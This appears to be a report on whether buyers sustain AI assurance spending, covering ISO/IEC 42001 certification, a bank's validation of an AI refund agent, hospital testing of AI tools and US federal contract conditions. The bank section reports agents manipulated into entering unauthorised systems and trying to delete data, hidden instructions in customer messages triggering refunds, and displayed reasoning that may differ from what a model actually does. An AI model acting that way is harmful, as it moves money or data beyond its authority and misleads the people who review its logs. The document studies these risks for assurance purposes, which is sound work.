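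Published estimates of the number of certified organisations are small. Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), an October press release from a Malaysian technology company, claims that fewer than 400 organisations worldwide hold the certificate. Aventra had just obtained one and benefits from making it sound exclusive. According to the glossary entry that describes IBM's scope, the first hundred organisations passed in early 2026. Local news also suggests that the certificate is still rare. In March 2026, BSI announced its first in Saudi Arabia, awarded to the country's standards agency (BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026)). In July, iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported what was believed to be the island's first.

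If Aventra is roughly right, ISO/IEC 42001 has less than 0.5% as many certificates as ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, which had 96,709 at the end of 2024. The AI standard is much younger, so the gap is weak evidence of how many certificates it will eventually have.

A future jump in the number of AI certificates could come partly from better reporting, as the jump in ISO/IEC 27001 certificates may have. Those certificates appear to have doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, from 47,291 to 96,709, but reporting changed at about the same time. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, credits a new rule with filling CertSearch, the database behind the 2024 figures. Mesopartner, a consultancy, had earlier warned that counts from different years are hard to compare because important certifiers sometimes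 do not take part.

### What it costs

Certifiers seldom publish prices. KPMG says the cost depends partly on the company's size, its number of sites and uses of AI, and whether it already runs other ISO systems. Besides the auditors' fees, a company may pay for a pre-audit, consultants and new monitoring software.

MarketsandMarkets' *Management System Certification Market worth $66.78 billion by 2032* (2026) estimates that the market for certification to all management-system standards is worth $50.78 billion in 2026. Dividing this by the survey's 3.28 million certificates gives a rough average of $15,500 per certificate per year. The true average is probably lower, because the market includes certificates that the survey does not count. MarketsandMarkets also sells market research and may define the market generously. But the average excludes the certified company's own staff time, and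 a large AI developer would be harder to audit than a typical small manufacturer.

Companies with other certificates can save by combining the work. Dynascale, the Isle of Man firm, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 in a single audit. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics company, started from its existing information-security processes when it implemented the AI standard.

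Suppose the bank's chatbot vendor pays $15,500 a year for audits and twice that for staff time, for a total of $46,500. At a 50% margin, the certificate covers its cost if it saves $93,000 of annual sales, which could be a single contract with a bank. For a frontier developer with revenue of $10 billion, a deliberately high guess for the annual cost is $5 million, or 0.05% of revenue. At the same margin, the developer would need to protect $10 million of annual sales to cover it.

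A developer could easily afford to keep a certificate this cheap in a downturn, but could still cut a safeguard team that costs many times more.

### Whether buyers insist on it

Most claims about demand come from companies with a commercial interest in making them. Aventra claims its certificate lets business clients skip supplier reviews that take months. Oracle presents the standard as likely to become the baseline for AI management systems and cites a McKinsey survey to argue that lack of trust holds back AI adoption. Neither company names a customer who refused to buy without the certificate.

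The number of certificates is better evidence of whether buyers require certification. If only a few hundred organisations are certified, few buyers can be refusing to deal with uncertified suppliers, because they would have almost no suppliers to choose from. Buyers could more easily require certification from AI developers and cloud providers, since the largest already have it. For the many smaller vendors between those companies and the buyers, the certificate is at most an advantage over competitors. A bank also reviews suppliers itself, and a sensible bank would still review a certified supplier, but more briefly.

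BSI reports that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Only a few hundred certificates have been issued, so most of those organisations are probably doing something much less demanding than certification. "Taking steps" might mean reading the standard or copying parts of it into an internal policy. BSI sells both the standard and the audits, so it has reason to report strong interest.

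Regulation may account for much of the demand that exists. KPMG lists the expectation of strict enforcement of the EU's AI Act first among the drivers of interest in Europe. However, the certificate is a weak way to prepare for that law. KPMG calls it a practical basis for demonstrating compliance, but DQS, also a seller, says in *ISO 42001 explained* that the standard alone does not confer compliance.

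In July 2026, Europe's standards bodies published a rival standard for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the law, a benefit that ISO/IEC 42001 does not offer. Bologa expects companies to adopt both, because the ISO certificate is recognised worldwide, but thinks that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. In a downturn, a small vendor that can afford only one would have good reason to keep the European standard for its legal benefit.

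### Whether certification changes what companies do

Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023*, a certifier's sales page, promises "fewer operational incidents." It is too early to test that claim, because researchers would need to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones over several years, and most certified companies have held their certificates for less than two. Researchers would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to apply.

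There is some testimony that the standard changes how companies work. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told Bologa that standards had given it structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. At TVS SCS UK, implementing the standard involved internal audits and a set of metrics for the company's AI assistant. These are improvements in how a company keeps track of its AI, but they concern deployers and product companies, which may have had little in place before. A frontier developer with a large safety team has less to gain from a requirement to appoint someone responsible for risk.

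The payment arrangement gives more cause for doubt. A certifier that fails too many clients will lose business to one that fails fewer. KPMG also sells pre-audits, which are practice runs for the certification audit, and a firm that has sold a client a pre-audit will find it awkward to fail that client later. Dynascale's auditors found nothing wrong with its management system. That could mean that the company was well prepared or that the auditors were easy to satisfy, and a customer can't tell which from the certificate.

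Auditors also rely heavily on evidence the company supplies, such as policies, logs and internal audit results. An auditor who samples these records is more likely to be fooled by fabricated ones than an auditor who tests the system directly.

SOC 2, a type of report that many software buyers already request, has similar weaknesses. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The provider chooses and pays the firm, describes its own system and designs its own controls. The more demanding version, Type II, covers how the controls worked over a period of months and lists the firm's tests and any exceptions. It therefore gives a buyer more information than an ISO certificate would, but only if the buyer reads it carefully.

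To address the gap between process and product, *CEDAR-42001* proposes keeping the auditor's verdict on the management system and adding a separate diagnosis of the AI system itself. The paper applies the method retrospectively to a Cruise robotaxi accident. Buyers could ask for the same combination now by requesting test results alongside the certificate, but they would again have difficulty judging the tests.

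In response to some of these doubts, defenders of certification argue well that a documented process is harder to dismantle than an informal one. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends making red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) part of the management system so that it "survives staff changes, vendor shifts, and product pivots." For example, a developer's documents might name a manager responsible for misuse testing and commit the company to a test every three months. If an executive cancels the tests to save money, the manager can point to the written commitment, and auditors may notice the missing results at the next surveillance audit. Without the documents, the tests could stop without anyone outside the team noticing.

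This protection works best against neglect. An executive determined to cut spending can first change the documents by moving the tests from quarterly to annual, accepting a higher level of risk or taking a product out of scope. Each change leaves a record and may need a justification, but the standard sets no minimum that would rule it out. The executive can also cut most of the manager's team while leaving the manager's title in place.

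Customers would probably notice the loss of a certificate sooner than a weakening of the process behind it. CertSearch, which had more than 65,000 registered users by January 2025, lets them verify accredited certificates and sends alerts when a certificate's status changes. A developer trying to save money during a downturn would therefore do better to keep paying the auditors and cut back the work they examine.

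## Banks as buyers of AI assurance

American banks have had official guidance on checking their models since 2011, years before vendors offered them language-model chatbots. They employ people to challenge models before relying on them. If customer demand protects safety spending anywhere, it should do so in banking.

Suppose the bank from the opening example now wants its chatbot to issue refunds. When a customer complains about a duplicate card charge, the chatbot checks the account and returns the money, which makes it an AI agent. The vendor builds the agent on a frontier developer's model.

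In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which covers purchases like this one. The draft sets out twelve voluntary practices and describes what some banks already do. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version came out in October with additions on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

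The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation* has a useful list of the evidence a bank might want. The company has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and would benefit if banks asked for more outside assessment.

| Step | What the vendor supplies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | A description of the agent and the systems it can reach | The bank |
| Questionnaire | Documents about the model, certificates, test summaries, data terms | The vendor for answering, the bank for checking |
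| Independent validation | A test version, permission settings, refund limits, sample logs | The bank, plus the vendor for repairs |
| Contract | Commitments on audits, notice of changes, logs and exit | Both sides |
| Approval | Proof that it fixed what the testers found | Mostly the bank |
| Monitoring | Logs, incident reports, notices of changes | The vendor for producing them, the bank for reviewing them |

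The last column follows from who does each job. A vendor can try to recover its share through the price.

### How the purchase works

The bank begins by rating the agent. The FSB draft separates materiality, or how much the bank depends on a use of AI, from risk, or how much harm that use could do. The refund agent is not very material, because staff could take over if it failed, but it is risky, because it can move money and read account data. A higher rating brings more documentation, deeper testing and closer human oversight, so the rating largely determines how much assurance the bank will buy. A manager who wants the agent quickly has a reason to argue for a low rating, so the draft calls for a separate risk team to make its own assessment.

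The bank then sends the vendor a questionnaire. Some internationally active banks ask for a standard disclosure, often called an AI card, with more detail for riskier uses. The vendor can attach the developer's model card, which describes a model's data, uses and limitations, and any certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001. The developer writes one model card for all its customers, so one more bank costs it almost nothing. But a model card may describe how the developer built the model without explaining how a bank can safely connect the model to the bank's own systems. The answers may also overstate what the evidence shows. EthicAI, a British firm that sells independent assurance, told the FSB that it sees a gap between what organisations attest and what they can support with evidence.

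People outside the team that wants the agent then test it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company uses the example of a hypothetical refund agent. The testers have to confirm that the agent can use only approved tools and cannot exceed its authority or transaction limits. The vendor shows them the settings that enforce these restrictions, the limits, and records of the agent's calls to the payment software. A tester then tries to make the agent issue unauthorised refunds, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job.

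DIGIT describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found through such testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

A test that finds no problems is harder to interpret. If 300 independent attempts to get an unauthorised refund all fail, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of the same kind would succeed. But fraudsters will try other kinds of attempt, and they can keep trying until one works.

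The contract has to keep this evidence current. If the developer replaces the model three months after launch, the bank's test results describe a system it no longer runs. Banks ask for notice of changes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company would also have them retest after a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its authority to make payments, though usually only the affected parts. Banks also want audit rights, access to information and an exit plan, which might rely on a second supplier or on staff who can issue refunds by hand. Some banks read vendors' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank approved.

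A named manager then approves, restricts or rejects the agent. The examples in the FSB draft suggest that banks would be cautious. In one, an institution bars a new agent from all financial transactions until the institution has done more testing. In another, an institution keeps its agents away from financial accounts and customers. A refund agent deals with both, so the bank might start by letting it propose refunds for an employee to approve.

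After launch, staff review a sample of the agent's work. Suppose it issues 100,000 refunds a year and 100 of them are wrong. Checking a random 2% means 2,000 reviews, which take about 167 hours at five minutes each. The sample has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong refund.

### What the audit trail should record

Reviewers need a record of what the agent did. For one refund, the audit trail would contain the customer's message, the transactions the agent looked up, its call to the payment software with the account and amount, the permissions it used, the result of the check against the refund limit, any approval by an employee, and the payment itself. An investigator can tell from this trail whether the agent refunded a charge that never existed or the payment software sent the money twice.

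The FSB draft also suggested logging a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But an annex to the draft warned that the steps a language model displays may differ from those it follows. A model might write that it was refunding a duplicate charge when an instruction hidden in the customer's message had triggered the payment.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company asked the FSB to resolve the contradiction in favour of execution records (logs of inputs, actions, permissions and results). It would keep a model's own explanations only as unverified supplementary material. MSP Advisory, another respondent, also opposed treating the reasoning a model displays as evidence good enough for an examiner.

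To settle a disputed refund, a bank needs execution records, which show what an agent did but much less about why. Displayed reasoning is unreliable, but it can give researchers clues about what a model is trying to do. A bank that relies on execution records has little reason to press developers to make displayed reasoning more faithful.

### Where the conditions come from

Much of this practice was based on SR 11-7, the American guidance issued in 2011. Both banks and their service providers relied heavily on it, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

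Three federal regulators replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still treats validation of vendors' models as good practice, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a traditional statistical model that scores loan applications but not the refund agent.

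The new guidance is also unenforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, one of the three regulators, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. For now, bankers have to sort out many of the questions about agents on their own, according to a critical article in American Banker.

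Expectations about outside suppliers fill part of the gap. A bank remains accountable for what its AI does even when another company built it, and the FSB draft refers banks to existing third-party-risk guidance that applies whatever technology a supplier uses. The FSB's own practices are not binding, and Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop them to address risks from frontier models, though some would help.

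The bank therefore has no specific duty under American model-risk guidance to validate its refund agent. Some banks do similar work anyway. The FSB draft describes internationally active banks that put AI from suppliers through the same governance as AI they build themselves, with extra steps where they lack enough information about it. They plausibly do this out of self-interest, since a bank loses its own money when an agent pays the wrong people. If these banks keep validating agents under the looser American guidance, that will be good evidence that their demand for assurance does not depend on regulators.

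### Who receives the money

Bank spending on AI assurance is hard to isolate because the validators, lawyers and security staff who review an AI agent also review other models and suppliers. Spending on tools varies. Some large banks in the FSB draft keep their inventory of AI systems in dedicated software, while others that use less AI rely on spreadsheets.

A rough calculation, using hypothetical labour and assessment costs, shows where the money for one purchase might go. Suppose staff time costs $4,000 a week. The bank uses 20 weeks ($80,000) and pays an outside assessor $25,000. The vendor uses 6 weeks ($24,000) to answer questions and fix problems. Testers send the agent 10,000 messages. At Claude Sonnet 5's list price, about $6,000 for a million short chatbot messages, the developer earns $60. An agent may process much more text than a chatbot, but even ten times as much would earn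 the developer only $600, less than 0.5% of the total.

So the bank's assurance budget pays for almost none of the developer's safeguard staff. The bank can influence the developer only because it might take its business elsewhere. At the same price per message, an agent that handles ten million messages a month would bring the developer $720,000 a year, which is 0.007% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. A thousand such customers would account for about 7%, which is enough to influence the developer, but only if they ask for the same things.

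### How much leverage banks have

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has more bargaining power than almost any other. Its head of information security, Patrick Opet, used that power publicly in April 2025 in *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. Opet (2025) complained that fierce competition had led software companies to put new features ahead of security. Over three years, several of the bank's suppliers had suffered security incidents, and the bank had to isolate some of them from its systems. Opet wanted "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" rather than reliance on annual compliance checks, and he urged other customers to reject unsafe ways of connecting suppliers' software to their own.

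*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reported that the letter attracted attention at the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity event, and well beyond. But Opet set no deadline and named no product that JPMorgan would stop buying. The letter is good evidence of what a powerful bank wants, but it doesn't show that suppliers provided it. It also suggests that the usual questionnaires and yearly audits had not been enough, even for JPMorgan.

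Pressure from buyers had a clearer effect on Salesforce, whose clients pushed it towards Anthropic, but this does not show that Anthropic changed Claude in response.

Frontier developers are in a stronger position than most software vendors because banks have few alternatives to them. Banks often have limited information about a supplier's training data, its model or its use of their data. The FSB draft suggests that if a developer refuses an audit, the bank should test more, supervise more closely, confine the AI to less important work or, if none of this is enough, decline to use it. The bank pays for the extra testing and supervision, and the developer loses revenue only if the bank uses its model less or not at all.

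Banks could gain bargaining power by acting together. The draft mentions pooled audits, in which several institutions share the work of examining one supplier. A developer that would refuse an audit when only $720,000 in annual revenue is at stake might accept one on behalf of several hundred banks. It would also need to answer their common questions only once.

The list of respondents to the consultation is weak evidence of who cares most about these conditions. The FSB (2026) lists more than 120, including JPMorgan Chase, UBS, Visa and several small companies that sell AI governance or security services. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are not listed under their own names, although trade groups such as techUK may have represented some of them.

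### What a bank's tests leave out

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company argues that testing the model alone cannot show whether a bank has its agent under control, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, permissions and limits. This is a good reason to test the whole system, but the bank learns little from those tests about how the model behaves elsewhere. An agent that handles refunds perfectly may run on a model that would help a stranger write malware, or that would behave badly when its developer used it to train a successor.

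The bank can also protect itself without a better model. If the payment software rejects any refund above $50, the limit holds whatever the model does. The FSB draft recommends a similar approach, giving agents only the permissions they need for their tasks. Such limits probably prevent more losses than asking more questions about the model, but they also give the bank less reason to pay extra for a trustworthy one.

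Resistance to hidden instructions is an exception. Thousands of fraudulent $50 refunds would still be expensive, so the bank gains directly if the developer makes its model harder to trick. Banks' demand is most likely to support the developer's own safeguard work on problems where a weakness in the model costs the bank money.

Other risks fall mostly outside the bank. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned the FSB that the financial system could be in danger if many institutions' AI systems behave alike. A bank would not find that problem by testing its own agent, and could do little about it alone.

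### Whether banks would ask for less in a downturn

A slump in the AI industry would not necessarily reduce banks' income, and banks pay for assurance out of that income. A bank could therefore keep testing its AI agents while investors were abandoning AI companies. It would probably buy fewer new agents and so commission fewer validations, but it would still need to monitor the agents already in use and would still bear the cost of their mistakes. This makes banks a steadier source of demand than start-ups that depend on investors' confidence in AI.

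If the bank's own profits fell, it could spend less on assurance without breaking any rule. The FSB's practices allow an institution to match its effort to its size and to the risk of each use. Managers could give an agent a lower risk rating, put off a retest or review fewer refunds. Cutting the sample of refunds from 2% to 1% would save about 83 hours a year and reduce the chance of catching at least one of the 100 wrong refunds from 87% to 63%. The bank would still have a monitoring programme and a complete audit trail.

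Supervisors might become stricter when money is short. American regulators issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, while banks were still recovering from the financial crisis, and replaced it with looser guidance in 2026, during the AI boom. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that supervision weakens whenever money is short.

Contracts also slow any retreat, because a vendor that has agreed to audits and notice of changes generally owes them until the contract ends.

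## Hospitals as buyers of AI assurance

Hospitals have at least as much reason as banks to check the AI they buy, because a mistake can injure a patient, but many have far less money to do so.

Suppose a hospital wants two products. One is an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The other is a diagnostic aid that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

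### What the hospital needs and who supplies it

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit founded by clinicians, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which gives voluntary guidance for purchases like these. The table draws on this guidance.

| Need | What the vendor can supply | What the hospital must fund |
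|---|---|---|
| Privacy terms | A contract limiting how it uses patient data, plus encryption and access controls | Lawyers, and any audit of the vendor |
| Validation on its own patients | Earlier test results, and perhaps help with a local test | Patient records, analysts, and clinicians to judge the results |
| Monitoring | Notice of updates, and sometimes a dashboard | Regular checks and a way to report errors |
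| A named lead | Someone to contact | That person's time |

Privacy terms cost a vendor the least of these because it can offer much the same contract to every hospital. Validation has to be local because hospitals differ. *Machine Learning in Health Care*, a 2019 paper, describes a model for predicting a bowel infection at two academic medical centres. Some of the top risk factors at one centre were protective at the other.

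Analysts can check the sepsis aid by running it on past patients and comparing its warnings with what happened. A scribe is harder to check because a clinician has to compare its notes with the consultation to catch errors. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, AI-written notes may leave out relevant negative findings, add unsupported details or confuse the order of events. Some clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said their trial periods were too short for a full assessment.

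A model that passes its first test can still get worse later, which is called drift. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a model at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, so that doctors remember to discuss end-of-life care with them. The model's predictions became 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic, and it failed hundreds of times to prompt that conversation. A routine check revealed the problem. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the model, said that many institutions do not routinely monitor theirs.

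### How many hospitals test their AI

In an American Medical Association survey of doctors, 88% said robust safety validation was critical to wider adoption of AI, and 86% said the same of assurances about privacy (HIT Consultant, 2026).

The best evidence of what hospitals do is a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. The 2023 survey covered 2,425 hospitals, and about 65% of them used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. These models estimate risks such as sepsis or a missed appointment. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of the hospitals using them had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias.

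*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the 2024 edition. Among hospitals with predictive models, 66% had checked most or all of them for accuracy, 53% had checked most or all for bias, and 53% monitored most or all after launch. About a third did none of the three for most of their models.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal report on the same survey, gives higher figures of 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. This is probably because it leaves out missing answers and counts a narrower group of users. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, while the share that tested any rose only from 80% to 82%. The improvement therefore came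 mainly from hospitals that already tested some of their models and began testing more.

These figures probably overstate how much hospitals test their AI. Only about half of the invited hospitals replied, and those that test their AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it. The respondent usually ran the hospital's health IT and could count anything from a quick comparison to a full study as an evaluation.

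Hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. In 2025, 77% of 2,203 US hospitals used it and 73% had AI scribes (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The share using generative AI built into their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' files, rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals tested these tools, so the national evidence on testing still concerns older kinds of AI. In the 2024 data, 40% of hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, and another 40% planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one of the checks, 61% already used it. This indirect evidence suggests that more careful hospitals bought generative AI later but still intended to buy it.

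Testing also matters because good average results can hide bad errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and found that tools with good average quality could still make serious mistakes and need a lot of checking by staff.

Hospitals have set up AI governance structures faster than they have built audit records. In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance structure for AI, up from 40% a year earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. But *The VIBE-HI framework* cites another 2025 survey, of 650 hospital leaders, in which only 22% were confident they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days.

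### Rich and poor hospitals

In the 2023 survey, hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals in larger health systems were more likely to test their models locally. The study's lead author, Paige Nong, warned of a "growing digital divide" that could threaten patient safety. Chang and colleagues similarly found that in 2024, small, rural and independent hospitals tested less than others.

Poorer hospitals also use less AI, which limits the harm. After adjusting for size, location and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the top fifth by operating margin were about 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to use generative AI in 2025.

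That protection may be weakening. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but the gap for generative AI was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. An AI scribe is easier to install than a sepsis model because it needs less connection to a hospital's other data, so hospitals with nobody to test a scribe can still adopt one.

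### The Joint Commission's certificate

The 2025 guidance has seven elements. Besides the four needs in the table, they include training staff, assessing bias and confidentially reporting AI-related safety events to an independent body. Hospitals should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that only help with paperwork.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned this into a voluntary certificate. The certificate covers the organisation and does not validate any AI product, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in this respect, though the inspection sounds more thorough than a review of policies.

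Joel Klein of Hackensack Meridian Health, the first holder of the Joint Commission's AI certification, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the health system's inventory and asked for everything related to it, including the vendor's contract and the data staff had used to evaluate it. The assessor then asked users whether the tool helped them, or whether they knew it existed. Such questioning would make it hard for a hospital to pass off an unused policy as a working one, at least for the tool the assessor chose.

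The standard leaves many decisions to the hospital, partly to keep it affordable. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that early ideas about who should sit on an AI committee proved unrealistic for small hospitals, where the chief operating officer may also be "fixing the boiler". The concession is sensible, but it means that certificates held by a rural clinic and a university hospital could represent very different amounts of testing.

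Healthcare Dive reports that organisations pay a fee based on their type and size. Preparation probably costs more than the fee. Hackensack Meridian finished the process in three weeks, but it had been using its own AI governance framework for four years.

Two months after the launch, Hackensack Meridian was still being reported as the first holder. Its 18 hospitals are about 0.4% of the country's roughly 4,400 non-federal general hospitals. The partners had aimed to spread good AI practice to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). The Coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, says many member health systems are preparing to apply. The American College of Radiology has also launched an accreditation programme for AI in radiology, which will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation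 program for radiology facilities*).

Uptake could rise quickly if the certificate became mandatory. The National Law Review expects the guidance to inform future accreditation. Many hospitals rely on Joint Commission accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, so few could ignore an AI requirement that was part of it.

### What it costs to check a model

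Few published figures show what it costs to validate a hospital's AI models, and the two most useful cover different work. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours spread over eight to ten months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $5,750 per model. *Machine Learning in Health Care* gives $220,000 for a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis, but this includes developing and integrating the tool as well as validating it. The cost of validating a purchased model probably lies between the two figures, and nearer the lower one for a hospital that already employs staff who can do the work.

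Hospitals that used AI in 2025 had about nine uses for it on average. The following example compares the cost of auditing each use once with the surplus of two hypothetical hospitals, each with a 2% operating margin.

| | Small hospital | Large health system |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Surplus at a 2% margin | $1 million | $40 million |
| Nine audits at $5,750 each | 5.2% of surplus | 0.13% of surplus |
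| One tool at $220,000 | 22% of surplus | 0.55% of surplus |

The small hospital might have fewer AI uses to audit, but each audit would cost it about as much as it costs the large system. It may also have to hire someone who can do the work. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, doubted that even one American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Stanford's audits suggest he was too pessimistic about the best-funded hospitals, but he may well have been right about small ones.

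Small hospitals also have fewer patients to test on. If the sepsis aid catches 80% of cases, a hospital needs about 60 patients with sepsis to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. A hospital that treats 600 such patients a year reaches that number in about five weeks, while one that treats 30 needs two years. Old records can supply the patients for a first test, but monitoring requires new patients. The small hospital could therefore use a failing model for two years before it had enough data of its own to see the problem clearly.

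Sharing the work would lower the cost to each hospital, which may be one reason members of health systems test more. If 18 hospitals shared one $5,750 audit, each would pay about $320, but pooling their patients' data could hide a problem at one site.

### What vendors include in the price

Most hospitals buy generative AI from other companies. Among hospitals using it in 2025, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from their electronic health record supplier. Large AI companies also sell products for healthcare. TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* names Google's MedLM and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which drafts clinical notes.

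It is unclear how much of the price of such products pays for assurance. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI expect some vendors to build monitoring into the product or its support contract and some hospitals to buy it separately. As with bundled misuse filters, a hospital saves nothing by dropping monitoring that comes with the subscription, but the vendor can let the monitoring get worse, and a hospital without analysts would struggle to notice.

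Hospitals may also rely on familiarity instead of testing. In the survey of 233 health systems, 80% said that existing vendors, or firms working with them, had a significant advantage over new ones. A vendor that already has a contract with the hospital therefore has less need to offer better evidence to win business.

Vendors supply some of this evidence because federal rules require it. In December 2025 the government proposed to stop requiring AI model cards to certify health-record software, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. Large hospitals could demand the same information by contract, but a small hospital that relied on the published card would have little power to do so.

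As with banks, very little of what hospitals spend on checking AI reaches frontier developers. But the company that sold a hospital its AI scribe hears the complaints first, and has good reason to press its model supplier for a model that invents fewer details in notes.

### Whether a hospital could keep paying

Like banks, hospitals would not lose income directly if AI investment collapsed. They are also likely to keep using AI when their own money is short. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of 120 surveyed health systems used AI, up from 59% in 2025. The firm behind the survey named financial pressure as one of the reasons. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics (2026) that an AI scribe "probably kind of pays for itself" through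 time savings alone.

The checks are easier to cut than the scribe, because doctors will contact a manager the same day if the scribe is cancelled, but it may be years before anyone mentions a cancelled quarterly review of its notes. If the small hospital's margin fell from 2% to 0.5%, the nine audits would take 21% of its surplus instead of 5%. At a margin of zero, it would have to cut something else to fund them, perhaps a nurse's post. Its managers might be unable to pay for the audits even if they valued them as much as before.

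An AI slump could also raise hospitals' assurance costs. If the vendor of an AI scribe closed, a hospital using it would have to validate a replacement. If the vendor survived by cutting support staff, a hospital that had relied on its monitoring would have to pay for its own or go without.

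## The US government as a buyer that asks for more safeguards and for fewer

The US government attaches conditions to the AI it buys, as banks and hospitals do, but a president can order changes to them. In 2025 and 2026, federal agencies asked AI vendors for security assessments, documents about their models and evidence of political neutrality. The Pentagon also asked Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with the company.

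### Conditions in federal contracts

A federal agency buying a chatbot to answer questions about benefits would follow two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and would normally look for a vendor with a federal security authorisation. The table also includes a Pentagon instruction and a clause proposed in 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies.

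| Condition | What it asks of the vendor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-22, April 2025 | Limits on using government data | In force for new purchases |
| OMB memo M-26-04, December 2025 | Documents about the model, and compliance with two "unbiased AI" principles | In force until December 2027 unless OMB changes the date |
| FedRAMP authorisation | An assessment of cloud security | In force |
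| Pentagon instruction, January 2026 | Permission for "any lawful use" | Ordered for all Pentagon AI contracts |
| GSA clause, 2026 | Permission for any lawful government use | Proposed |

M-25-22 tells agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. This rule protects the agency's own information, much as a bank's data terms protect the bank.

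Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) requires language models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation.

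Most of this costs a large developer as little as the documents it gives banks. An agency can also ask for more, including the vendor's tests for political bias, the kinds of output its safety filters block, and any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. These requests could lead vendors to spend money on real work, but they direct that work towards bias. For example, the memo mentions red teaming as a way to find biased outputs, and it sets no minimum for how often a model must refuse to help with fraud or malware.

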